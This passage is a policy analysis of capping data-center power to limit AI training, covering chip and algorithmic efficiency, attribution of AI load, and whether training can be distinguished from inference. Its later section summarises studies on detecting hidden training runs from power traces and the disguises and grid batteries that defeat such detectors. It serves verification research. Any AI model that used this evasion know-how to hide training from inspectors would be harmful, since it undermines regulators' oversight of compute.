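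The site trend agrees closely with chip data. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, had doubled every two years. But the two results are not independent, because Epoch AI uses chip efficiency to estimate the computing at most of its sites. The site trend is also imprecise. Epoch AI fitted the computing trend to only ten record-setting observations, and when it varied the data within plausible errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. With power growing 2.3 times a year, computing per megawatt could be flat or growing by as much as 2.2 times a year. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since an error in a site's power affects both trends in the same direction.

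Comparing the two Colossus sites gives a cruder check that depends less on Epoch AI's models. Colossus 1 opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, or about 690 per megawatt by the formula above. Colossus 2 had reached 1,175 per megawatt by June 2026, which is growth of about 35% a year.

Suppose a government limits a company to 1 GW of IT power, and new chips deliver 40% more compute per megawatt each year. How much compute the company gains depends on how often it replaces its chips. The table compares a company that replaces all its chips every year with one that replaces a fifth of them, measured by power.

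| Year | All chips new (H100-equivalents) | One-fifth replaced each year (H100-equivalents) | IT power for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,175,000 | 1,175,000 | 14 MW |
| 1 | 1,645,000 | 1,269,000 | 10 MW |
| 2 | 2,303,000 | 1,495,000 | 7.3 MW |
| 3 | 3,224,000 | 1,904,000 | 5.2 MW |
| 4 | 4,514,000 | 2,572,000 | 3.7 MW |
| 5 | 6,319,000 | 3,601,000 | 2.6 MW |

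After five years, the same gigawatt supports 5.4 times as much computing with all-new chips and 3.1 times as much with gradual replacement. This growth is the main technical objection to a power cap, and it is a serious one. But under a fixed cap, computing at the largest sites would at most double in two years, while it would grow about elevenfold if the current trend continued without a cap.

### Replacing chips within the same supply

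Replacing old chips under a fixed power cap needs no new land, substation or permit, but it costs more than getting the same gain from a new site. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking. The company in the table would spend roughly $26 billion to replace everything after one year, and would gain 470,000 H100-equivalents. Without a cap, it could get the same gain for about $11 billion by building a new 286 MW site with the new chips, and keep the old chips running.

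So a power cap more than doubles the price of that year's growth but doesn't prevent it. Selling the old chips would recover some of the cost. But if the buyer is in a country without a cap, the chips keep running there, and the world's total computation rises as much as it would have without the cap.

Upgrading the world's existing AI chips would gain less than the age of some of them might suggest, because sales have grown so quickly that most of the chips are recent. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW of facility power, and separately estimates their total computing capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. With the overheads Epoch assumes, that is about 940 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Raising all of these chips to Colossus 2's computation per megawatt would add only a quarter. Large gains under a power cap would have to come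 from chips that companies have yet to install.

A power meter would not show any of this if the new servers drew the same power as the old ones. The building may also look the same from above, unless the operator has to replace the cooling equipment.

### New chips and smaller numbers

Nvidia claims its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous one, Blackwell, which includes the chips at Colossus 2. At 40% a year, a gain that large would take five years. If the full gain applied to training, a 1 GW site could go from year 0 to year 5 of the table in a single upgrade.

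It probably doesn't. The figure is Nvidia's own, and a gain that large likely comes from faster memory and lower-precision arithmetic as well as more efficient circuits. Epoch AI's projections for sites opening in 2028 imply a smaller gain. It expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents and projects 1,632 MW of IT power there. The two numbers come from different updates, but together they suggest about 2,270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, roughly twice the figure for Colossus 2. Computation per megawatt would still be growing by more than 40% a year.

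Much of the recent progress depends on using fewer bits per number, which lets a chip do more operations per second and per joule. Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 4-bit numbers, about 2.7 times its 8-bit speed. In 8-bit arithmetic, it hardly improves on the B200. The first cluster at Colossus 2 has 110,000 B200s and the second has 110,000 B300s. By Epoch AI's count, the two clusters are equally fast, but the B300s draw 5% more power.

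Rubin continues the shift. In a 2026 reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov puts its 8-bit speed at 4.4 times its 16-bit speed, while the ratio on older chips was typically two. A developer who still trains in 16-bit would therefore gain much less from Rubin than one who has already moved to 8-bit.

Number formats complicate any claim about how much computation a megawatt supports. An operation on 4-bit numbers carries less information than one on 8-bit numbers, so 2.7 times as many operations is not 2.7 times as much useful work. Epoch AI considers 4-bit formats more likely in inference than in training. If developers learn to train reliably in 4-bit arithmetic, a software change will give existing sites more computing capacity without new chips or more power.

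Huawei's progress is uneven by the same measure. The Ascend 950 does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, and Building 6 at Horinger would have fewer H100-equivalents per megawatt than the buildings already running. The new chip's two pieces of silicon are smaller than the 910C's, probably because Huawei's Chinese manufacturer produces too many defects on large ones. The chip does add 4-bit arithmetic. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that Huawei has since moved up the release of its next chips by several quarters and doubled the expected 4-bit performance of one of them, the Ascend 960PR.

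Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two chip generations, up to the Ascend 970 in 2028. Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from putting more silicon into each chip package, because transistor density would rise by only about 20%. More silicon uses more power, so Huawei's computing per megawatt will probably improve more slowly than its computing per chip.

### More chips at lower power

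An operator at its power limit can also install extra chips and run all of them below full power. A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to its clock frequency times the square of its voltage. A lower frequency allows a lower voltage, so power falls faster than speed. In the ideal case, power is proportional to the cube of frequency, so a chip running at 90% of full speed would need about 73% of full power. Real chips save somewhat less power, because some current leaks whether or not the circuits are switching, and the chips need a minimum voltage to work.

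A chip that keeps 90% of its speed at 75% of its power does 20% more work per watt, but the gain for a whole site may be smaller because chips account for only about 57% of its IT power. The rest goes to the network and the other parts of the servers. If the power they use per chip stays the same when the chips slow down, the site can install 17% more chips and gets only 5% more computing. If it falls in proportion to the chips' power, the site can install a third more chips and gets the full 20%. The actual gain is probably between 5% and 20%.

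For a 1 GW site, 17% more servers would cost about $4.4 billion, which is a lot to pay for a 5% gain. Running more chips at a lower frequency makes more sense for inference, where chips often wait for memory and so lose little speed. It also makes sense for an operator that already owns chips it can't otherwise power.

Operators can oversubscribe in this way under a cap on peak metered power or rated IT power, but not under a cap on the nameplate capacity of the installed servers.

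### Better algorithms

Developers also find ways to get the same result with fewer operations, through better model designs, training methods and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would need 10<sup>26</sup> next year.

Evidence from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, points the same way. Its chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. On the assumptions above, training a model below that threshold over 100 days would take at most 14 MW in 8-bit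 arithmetic, or 28 MW in 16-bit.

backslashN calls this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computation, because small unmonitored sites may soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov is less alarmed. He points out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models but not necessarily the strongest, and guesses that one of those, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 16-bit arithmetic. That would be 85 MW for 100 days. In his view the outcome depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities require. But he also thinks that methods found in 2026 have already cut the requirement by a factor of about three, which would bring a model of that level down to 28 MW.

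Algorithmic gains and chip gains multiply. With chips improving 1.4-fold and algorithms sixfold each year, the power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 8.4 each year. A model that needs a gigawatt for 100 days today would need 119 MW over the same 100 days next year and 14 MW the year after. The calculation can't be extended very far, because the sixfold rate is an average from benchmark scores and could change quickly. Even at half that rate, algorithms would weaken a power cap much faster than chips do.

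Algorithmic progress also uses computing power, because researchers test ideas by training models, often many times. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A cap that left companies with less of it would therefore slow the discovery of better methods, unless they could make up for it with better-chosen experiments. It would do much less to stop a latecomer from using methods that others have already published or leaked.

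OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that would directly reflect algorithmic gains. AI companies would agree on limits to pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and would not go below each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan sees drawbacks in this too, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Measuring it also requires access to the company's models, while a major advantage of a power cap is that an inspector could check it without that access.

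### Tightening the cap

Supporters of a power cap can answer the objection about chip efficiency by proposing to lower the limit over time. To hold computing constant while compute per megawatt rises 40% a year, the limit has to fall by 29% a year. A cap of 1,000 MW would go to 714, 510, 364, 260 and, after five years, 186 MW. This assumes that operators replace all their chips every year. An operator that kept its original chips could run only 219,000 H100-equivalents after five years, 81% fewer than at the start. It would also have 814 MW of connected but unused capacity, which it could sell to other users. Keeping that capacity would shorten its breakout time.

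A schedule fixed in advance can also be far off, because nobody knows five years ahead how fast chips will improve. The table shows how much computing a company with all-new chips would have after five years if the cap fell by 29% a year and chips improved at a different rate.

| Actual yearly improvement per megawatt | Computing after five years, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.46 |
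| 1.4 times | 1.0 |
| 1.6 times | 1.9 |
| 2.2 times | 9.6 |

Indexing the cap to measured efficiency would correct these errors, but only after they occurred. If a chip with Rubin's claimed 5.4-fold gain came out in year 2, when the limit was 510 MW, a company that installed it throughout would have 2.8 times the intended computing until regulators adjusted the cap.

They would also have to decide whose efficiency to measure. An index based on the best chip on sale is easy to compile from data sheets, but it is unfair to operators who don't own that chip. One based on the chips each operator has installed is fairer but requires an inventory of those chips. With that inventory, a regulator could limit H100-equivalents directly and use megawatts mainly to check whether the inventory was complete.

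Choosing between a common schedule and separate ones would be hardest in an agreement between countries. Suppose two countries start with 1 GW each, one using Nvidia chips that improve on trend and the other using Huawei chips that stay at Horinger's level. Under a common schedule, both would be down to 186 MW after five years. The first would still have 1,175,000 H100-equivalents, while the second would have about 89,000. The first country's advantage would have grown from 2.5-fold to 13-fold, and the second would have little reason to stay in the agreement. Separate schedules would avoid this, but each country would have to accept the other's account of how good its chips are.

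Tightening the power limit works much less well against algorithmic progress. To hold constant the capability of the best model a company could train in 100 days, and not just the computation used to train it, the limit would have to fall by a factor of 8.4 each year. A 1,000 MW limit would drop to 119 MW, then 14 MW, then 1.7 MW in the third year, which would power about twelve NVL72 racks.

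## Telling AI power from other computing on the same site

Checking a cap on AI power requires knowing both a site's total power use and AI's share of it, while a cap on all data-center power requires only the total. Many sites run web services, storage, scientific simulations or cryptocurrency mining alongside AI, and the utility's meter records only the total, so AI's share has to be worked out separately (the attribution problem).

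British Columbia, Canada, already has a power limit that depends on telling AI data centers from conventional ones. The province's *Data Centre Facility and Hydrogen Production Facility Power Supply Regulation* (2026) restricts how much new capacity the provincial utility, BC Hydro, may offer in the two years from February 1, 2026. AI data centers can get 300 MW and conventional ones 100 MW, and AI data centers can also have whatever the conventional ones don't take. A site counts as an AI data center if at least 10% of its electricity goes to AI, including the cooling for it. Cryptocurrency mines belong to neither group.

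A site with 10% AI therefore counts entirely as AI, and a site with 9% counts entirely as conventional. A conventional data center that won the whole 100 MW could use almost 10 MW of it for AI. With Colossus 2's chips and a PUE of 1.2, that is enough to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under six months.

### AI's share of data-center electricity

The most widely used estimate comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. AI-focused data centers used 155 of the 485 terawatt-hours that data centers consumed worldwide in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which draws on IEA data. That share is rising quickly, since consumption grew 50% in 2025 at AI-focused data centers and 17% at data centers overall, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve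 rapidly*.

| Place and year | AI's share | What counts as AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 32% | Whole sites focused on AI | Our World in Data |
| United States, 2025 | About 40% | Whole sites focused on AI | Our World in Data |
| World, 2030 | 49% | Whole sites focused on AI | Our World in Data |
| United States, 2030 | 55% | AI servers, without cooling | Smith and colleagues |

The American shares are higher partly because much of the world's AI equipment is in the United States. Smith and colleagues may also overstate the American share, because they assume that all custom AI chips, such as Google's and Amazon's, go to American sites. They had no data on how many go abroad. But their 55% excludes cooling and electrical losses. Adding these at the PUE of 1.136 that they expect for AI facilities in 2030 raises AI's share to about 62%.

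Epoch AI estimates capacity rather than a share. It puts all AI chips sold through 2025 at 30 GW, which is the 12 GW the chips themselves would draw at full power, multiplied by 2.5 to cover everything around them. The IEA's 155 terawatt-hours works out to an average of 17.7 GW over the year, which is compatible with Epoch AI's figure. If AI capacity doubled during 2025, it averaged about 22 GW, and the IEA's figure would be 82% of that, just above the 60–80% that Epoch AI considers typical.

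AI's share of data-center consumption depends on the estimate of the total as well as the estimate for AI. The research company S&P Global puts the 2025 total at about 788 terawatt-hours, which is high partly because it includes cryptocurrency mining. The IEA's figure of 155 terawatt-hours for AI would be about 20% of that total.

All of these estimates are based on the equipment that companies bought or installed, not on measurements of what it does. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, calculates that 10 billion chatbot queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use about 2% of the electricity that AI-focused sites consume. Much of the rest probably goes to AI in search engines, social media feeds and advertising, but companies don't publish a breakdown. Anyone drafting a law would have to decide whether an algorithm that ranks advertisements counts as AI.

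### What an AI hall looks like

The latest AI equipment is easy to recognize from inside the hall. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to the IEA, and a rack the size of a refrigerator can weigh more than a pickup truck. Pipes carry liquid to the racks, and the network is unusually dense because the chips constantly exchange results. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 AI chips and 192 ordinary processors across 16 racks with 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per AI chip, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*.

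AI servers also have a distinctive electrical load, which can repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. But operators install batteries to smooth these swings, so a meter on the grid side of the batteries may not record them.

None of these signs is reliable alone. A threshold of 100 kW per rack would miss the CloudMatrix, which averages 35 kW per rack. It would also miss a hall with one eight-chip H100 server per rack, which would have about the same power density as an ordinary data center. Smith and colleagues even count some servers without AI chips as AI servers. These servers have two ordinary processors and extra memory. They can run smaller models but are unsuitable for most training.

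Liquid cooling can suggest AI computing at a site that does little or none. Berkeley Lab uses liquid to cool the chips in its scientific supercomputer Perlmutter and will do the same for the next one, Doudna (Berkeley Lab, 2025). The facility also has cooling towers, so it could look like an AI site from above.

Satellite images can sometimes distinguish the AI parts of a campus from the rest. At Horinger, builders began clearing land for three zones at the same time in October 2023. Epoch AI later found cooling capacity typical of AI in the West and South zones but not in the North Zone, and its estimate includes only buildings in those two zones. A limit on the whole campus's contracted capacity would also cover the North Zone.

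The presence of such cooling is stronger evidence of AI computing than its absence is of other computing. Amazon's standard data-center building has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI notes that it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. If each chip needs about 1 kW of IT power, 30,000 of them would use about 30 MW in a building that an analyst could mistake for an ordinary cloud data center. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

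### Three accounting rules

The simplest rule is to count all data-center power as AI power. This requires no inspectors inside the building and no definition of AI, but it also restricts banks, hospitals and websites. The rule needs a minimum size, because many servers are in rooms within ordinary commercial buildings. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimates that servers used 7% of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025.

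A second rule counts only the halls that the operator declares as AI, each with its own meter. The meter belongs between the batteries and the servers, where it measures IT power directly, so nobody has to divide up the power of a cooling plant that serves several halls. But it doesn't measure AI chips in undeclared halls, so inspectors would have to check those halls, or the regulator would have to trust the operator. In a similar case, BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026) leaves it to applicants in British Columbia to determine how much of a building's power is for an AI data center and how much is for a vertical farm.

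The third rule treats all power as AI power unless the operator shows otherwise. Records of what the servers were running would be poor proof, since an operator could alter them and they might expose customers' business. An inventory of the hardware is better, because a hall without GPUs or other AI chips can do little training. But a rule based on hardware would also count power used by GPUs for other work, such as climate simulation.

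### A 300 MW campus under each rule

Suppose a campus has 300 MW of rated IT power in three halls:

- An AI hall uses 120 MW. The operator has declared it, and it has its own meter.
- A cloud hall uses 130 MW, of which 30 MW goes to AI chips in ordinary racks and 100 MW to ordinary servers and storage.
- A scientific computing hall uses 50 MW for simulations on liquid-cooled GPUs.

The law allows this operator 200 MW for AI, and AI actually uses 150 MW. Ordinary cloud servers use another 100 MW. The operator can show that the servers using 90 MW of this have no AI chips, but the other 10 MW goes to customers who refuse inspection.

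| Rule | Counted as AI | Error | Effect of the 200 MW limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 300 MW | 150 MW too high | Must shut down 100 MW |
| Declared halls only | 120 MW | 30 MW too low | May add 80 MW of AI |
| Presume AI | 210 MW | 60 MW too high | Must shut down 10 MW or prove it isn't AI |

If the regulator counts all of the campus's power as AI, the cloud customers and the scientists are the ones harmed. The operator chooses what to shut down, and if AI is its most profitable business, it will keep all 150 MW of AI and turn off other servers. The regulator could avoid this by setting the limit at 300 MW, but the operator could then double its AI power. British Columbia's 10% test would also treat the whole campus as AI, since half of its power serves AI.

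If only declared halls count toward the cap, the error harms those the cap is meant to protect, such as the other countries in an agreement. The operator could add the permitted 80 MW and reach 230 MW of AI, 30 MW over the limit, while every meter reading complied.

Under the presumption, the scientists account for 50 MW of the error and the secretive customers for 10 MW. The operator has a reason to resolve both, perhaps by asking the customers to accept an inspection or move out. The presumption is the strongest of the three rules where inspectors can enter, because it puts the burden of proof on the operator, who has the best information. Where inspectors can't enter, counting everything is the only rule that doesn't depend on trusting the operator.

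The choice of rule matters little at a site built only for AI, where all three rules give nearly the same figure. It also matters less as AI's share of consumption grows. Worldwide in 2025, counting all data-center consumption included 2.1 units of non-AI consumption for each unit of AI consumption. On the IEA's projection, it would include about one unit in 2030.

### Moving power from cloud services to AI

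An operator can also increase its AI computing by switching existing power from other computing to AI. If the example campus replaced its 100 MW of ordinary servers with chips like those at Colossus 2, it would gain 117,500 H100-equivalents. With the same chips, the 150 MW it already uses for AI would provide about 176,000, so its AI computing would grow by two-thirds while the campus stayed at 300 MW.

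The potential to shift power to AI is large because most data-center power serves other uses. If governments froze the world's data-center consumption at its 2025 level of 485 terawatt-hours, AI could still use the full 465 terawatt-hours projected for it in 2030 if all other uses stopped. A shift that extreme is unlikely, but moving a tenth of the other load to AI would raise AI's consumption by a fifth.

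The building is one obstacle to conversion, because an ordinary hall has air cooling and power circuits for racks of about 10 kW each. The same 100 MW would feed about 600 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, but each draws 145 kW, so the operator would have to install liquid cooling and heavier circuits, and possibly strengthen the floor. It could avoid most of that work by putting one H100 server in each ordinary rack. That would provide 69,000 H100-equivalents, about 40% fewer than the NVL72 racks would. They would also be spread over some 8,600 racks, which makes it harder to connect them tightly enough for a large training run.

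Converting 100 MW would also cost about $2.6 billion, based on Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, and the operator would need to be able to get the chips.

Then there are the existing customers, who still need their websites and databases. The operator may be able to serve them with less power. Smith and colleagues note that a single processor can now have as many as 192 cores, so one-processor servers can do work that used to need two processors. Many ordinary servers are also mostly idle. In the same model, a server's average draw is

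*average power = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)*

If a server draws 30% of its maximum power when idle, two servers at 20% utilization together draw 88% of one server's maximum. One server at 40% utilization does the same work and draws 58%. Combining the work this way saves about a third of the energy and frees the second server's entire rated power for AI. Large cloud companies probably have less room to do this than a business running its own servers. They could also move ordinary services to server rooms too small for the cap to cover, or to another country.

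None of these obstacles apply to GPUs that already do other work. Changing the software could switch the 50 MW science hall from simulations to AI, raising the campus's AI power by a third without building work. A regulator that counts only declared halls would miss this switch, but under the presumption those 50 MW would already count as AI.

British Columbia's rules cover some changes in how a site uses its power. According to BC Hydro, a company that buys a factory with a 50 MW connection and wants to use 10 MW or more for a data center has to compete for the power like any new applicant. But the regulation limits only new capacity, so it doesn't appear to stop an existing data center from replacing its ordinary servers with AI chips.

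## Why a power cap cannot separate training from inference

Even a regulator who knows exactly how many megawatts go to AI doesn't know what the AI chips are doing with them. That is a problem for a government that wants to stop companies from training more powerful models but let the public go on using the existing ones. The argument that a power cap can't do this has four premises:

1. The same chips can train models and run them for users.
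2. Both tasks need about the same power, so a figure in megawatts carries no information about the task.
3. Operators can move chips from one task to the other quickly.
4. Training a leading model takes far less power than serving a large public.

If all four are true, a cap that leaves enough power for wide public use of AI also leaves enough for a frontier training run, one that produces a model among the most capable in the world.

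### Switching chips between tasks

The Nvidia GPUs at the largest sites can handle both training and inference, and a tenant often decides how to use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and that SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. The site's contract with the utility stays the same whether the tenant runs training or inference.

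Some newer chips are more specialized. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, from August 2026, describes a chip the company designed only for inference. If most public use moved to such chips, an inventory of hardware could partly separate training from inference, but a power cap still could not. Chips that serve more users per kilowatt would also free power for training under the same cap.

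Training and inference need comparable amounts of power, according to the review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), but training uses it more steadily. A steady load is still only weak evidence of training, because an operator can run other work when inference demand is low.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. Suppose an operator has 500 MW of inference chips like those at Colossus 2 and can spare them for eight hours a night. If the chips' network is fast enough for training, the operator could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in nine nights. A cap on capacity or peak power would not restrict this, though a limit on average metered power would count the extra energy.

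Switching a site from inference to training has some technical limits. Chips that serve users in many cities may lack the fast connections that a large training run needs. Power can also limit switching if a site has more servers than its supply could run at full power at once. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found about 21% spare power in inference but only 3% in training, where all the servers peak together. An operator who had used the spare power for more inference servers might have to turn off up to a fifth of the site's servers to train on the rest. That would slow a very large run but hardly affect one that needs only a small part of the site.

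### A frontier training run on 14 MW

Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and backslashN adds that this includes the later stages of training. On the assumptions used earlier for Colossus 2's chips, a 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 16,700 H100-equivalents, which would fill about 93 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks and use 14 MW of IT power. That is 1.4% of the power at a 1 GW site, and the operator could use the other 986 MW to serve users.

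Serving a large public takes much more power than the training run. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The company split its computing that year roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference for around a billion users, so inference had about 950 MW, nearly 70 times what the training run needs. If OpenAI stopped serving users, the chips used for inference could complete the run in two days.

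To rule out this run, a cap would have to hold each developer below 14 MW, but OpenAI already had about 200 MW at the end of 2023.

The argument is weaker for larger models. In the backslashN thread, Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big model, due to start training in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 16-bit arithmetic, which would need about 430 MW for 100 days. A company limited to 1 GW could still do this, but it would have to take capacity from users or experiments, or accept a longer run, such as 200 days at 215 MW. So a 1 GW cap can delay the largest runs or make them more expensive, but runs like those behind most of the 2026 Claude models would fit easily.

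### How companies divide their computing

The final training run accounts for a small part of an AI company's chip use. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' R&D budgets with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Most of the money went to experiments, to generating artificial training data and to models the companies never released. The table combines their results with other estimates.

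| Company and period | R&D | Inference | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | More than half | Less than half | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most | Less than a third | – |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | – | – | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | – | – | 22.6% |

The 2025 split for Anthropic comes from Epoch AI, which used press reports of $4.1 billion for training models and estimated $2.7 billion for inference. The 2026 figures come from the company's stock-market filing, which put the half-year computing bill at $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Z.ai and MiniMax are smaller Chinese companies that also disclosed their spending when they went public.

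The last column shows shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because chips are idle more during experiments. Even so, if OpenAI's 2024 ratio still held in 2025, final runs took only about 5% of its total computing budget.

A company can protect that 5% when its power falls. Suppose a company with 1,000 MW of IT power divides it as OpenAI seems to, and a new law limits the company to 500 MW.

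| Response | Users | Experiments and other R&D | Final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 500 MW | 450 MW | 50 MW |
| Cut everything by half | 250 MW | 225 MW | 25 MW |
| Cut experiments first | 400 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| Cut users first | 0 MW | 450 MW | 50 MW |

With Colossus 2's chips, 50 MW could power a training run of 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Even the company that cuts everything by half could complete a run of almost 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A company that gave up experiments would be slower to find better methods, but it could keep training large models with the methods it has.

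### Training that consists of inference

The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on problems such as programming tasks. The model generates many attempts at each problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

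In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, and generating them is inference. The chips do the same work as when the model answers a user, and the parameters change only afterward. Denain and Wu call reinforcement learning "inference-heavy" and assume that it uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining, for which they assume 15–35% of peak speed. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix.

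Lower efficiency raises the power a run needs. If half the operations in a 10<sup>26</sup> run were reinforcement learning at 10% of peak speed, the run would need about 32 MW for 100 days instead of 14 MW. That is still about 3% of a 1 GW site.

Training split between sites is a harder problem for a law. A developer could generate attempts at one site, send the text to another site where the parameters are updated, and then send the new parameters back. A ban on training at the first site would have to specify whether generating the attempts counts as training. If it does, inspectors would need to find out why a model is producing text, as well as whether it is.

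Even answers to paying customers can become training material. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. The electricity Anthropic used to generate those answers went to ordinary inference.

### Reading the task from the power trace

A site's power capacity doesn't show what its chips are doing, but measuring its power draw often enough might. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results before any of them can continue, so power rises and falls with each cycle. In the model in Ko and Zhu (2025), *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, the computing phase takes up 55–80% of the cycle. Inference has no such shared cycle because users' requests arrive at random.

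*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the power swings at 66.7 MW for 100,000 H100s, assuming that every chip drops from full power to idle. If power instead fell by about 30%, as in Ko and Zhu's model, the swing would be closer to 23 MW.

Three studies have tried to recognize training from measurements like these.

| Study | Where it measures | Data | Main result |
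|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one GPU, 10 million times a second | 930 recordings of real workloads | 97% accuracy without disguise |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors on the chip, once a second | Real workloads | About 98% accuracy on average across 20 kinds of disguise |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power supply of a whole facility, at least twice a second | Simulated | At least 96% of runs detected without disguise |

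In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads for five seconds at a time, and trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference and work unrelated to AI. They tested it on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mostly because the chip uses less power when it updates the parameters than in the steps before.

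They also recorded four attempts to disguise training as inference. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training in three of them and 48–88% in the fourth, which rose to at least 98% after they added a rule for that case. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. These are good results for a single GPU, but Colossus 2 has roughly 600,000 chips, so inspectors could put probes on only a sample.

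On-chip sensors would be cheaper. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp report that accuracy fell to about 43% against the most effective disguise. They consider it a bigger weakness that the operator's own software reads the sensors and could report false values.

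A meter on the facility's supply avoids both problems and is the closest match to a power cap. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) split each five-minute recording into short overlapping pieces and searched them for a rhythm that persists but drifts slowly. The search allows for drift because a real run speeds up and slows down with its slowest chip. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of runs without drift, but only 59% with slight drift.

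With the best disguise found, 13% of runs remained undetected after a day. In a small real training experiment, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% more compute.

The facility results come entirely from simulation. The team devised the part that represents inference and has not checked it against measurements. The detector also responds to any similar rhythm, including some kinds of bulk inference. Ordinary electricity meters are far too slow for the detector, which needs readings averaged over no more than half a second, while peak-demand readings often cover 15 minutes.

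Small training runs are also harder to detect. Kimpson and colleagues mostly simulated a training run that used 90% of the site's computing power, and the smallest share they tested was 20%. A 14 MW run at a 1 GW site would use 1.4%. The simulated site had four background training runs of about that size, and the team set the detector's threshold so that these runs would not trigger an alarm. Finding such a run would require separate meters for smaller parts of the site. It would make up 28% of the load on a meter covering 50 MW.

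#### Batteries that protect the grid

Grid operators have good reason to want the swings removed, because training cycles of one to ten seconds overlap with the slow oscillations to which large power grids are prone, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*. Engineers are developing equipment to smooth the load, such as the system in *EasyRider* (2026). A battery that discharges while the chips compute and recharges while they communicate can keep the load on the grid flat without slowing training.

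The same battery hides the rhythm from a meter on the grid side. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load completely, but they suggest putting a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, because its charging follows the training cycle. If the storage is inside the racks, the inspectors' meters must be there too. A law that required smoothing would need to provide for these meters from the start, because a regulator with only grid-side data would lose the evidence as the grid rules took effect.

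### Training spread over several sites

A power cap on each site doesn't limit a training run spread across many sites. A run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP that would take almost four years at one 100 MW site would take about 100 days across fifteen such sites, if the distance between them didn't slow it down.

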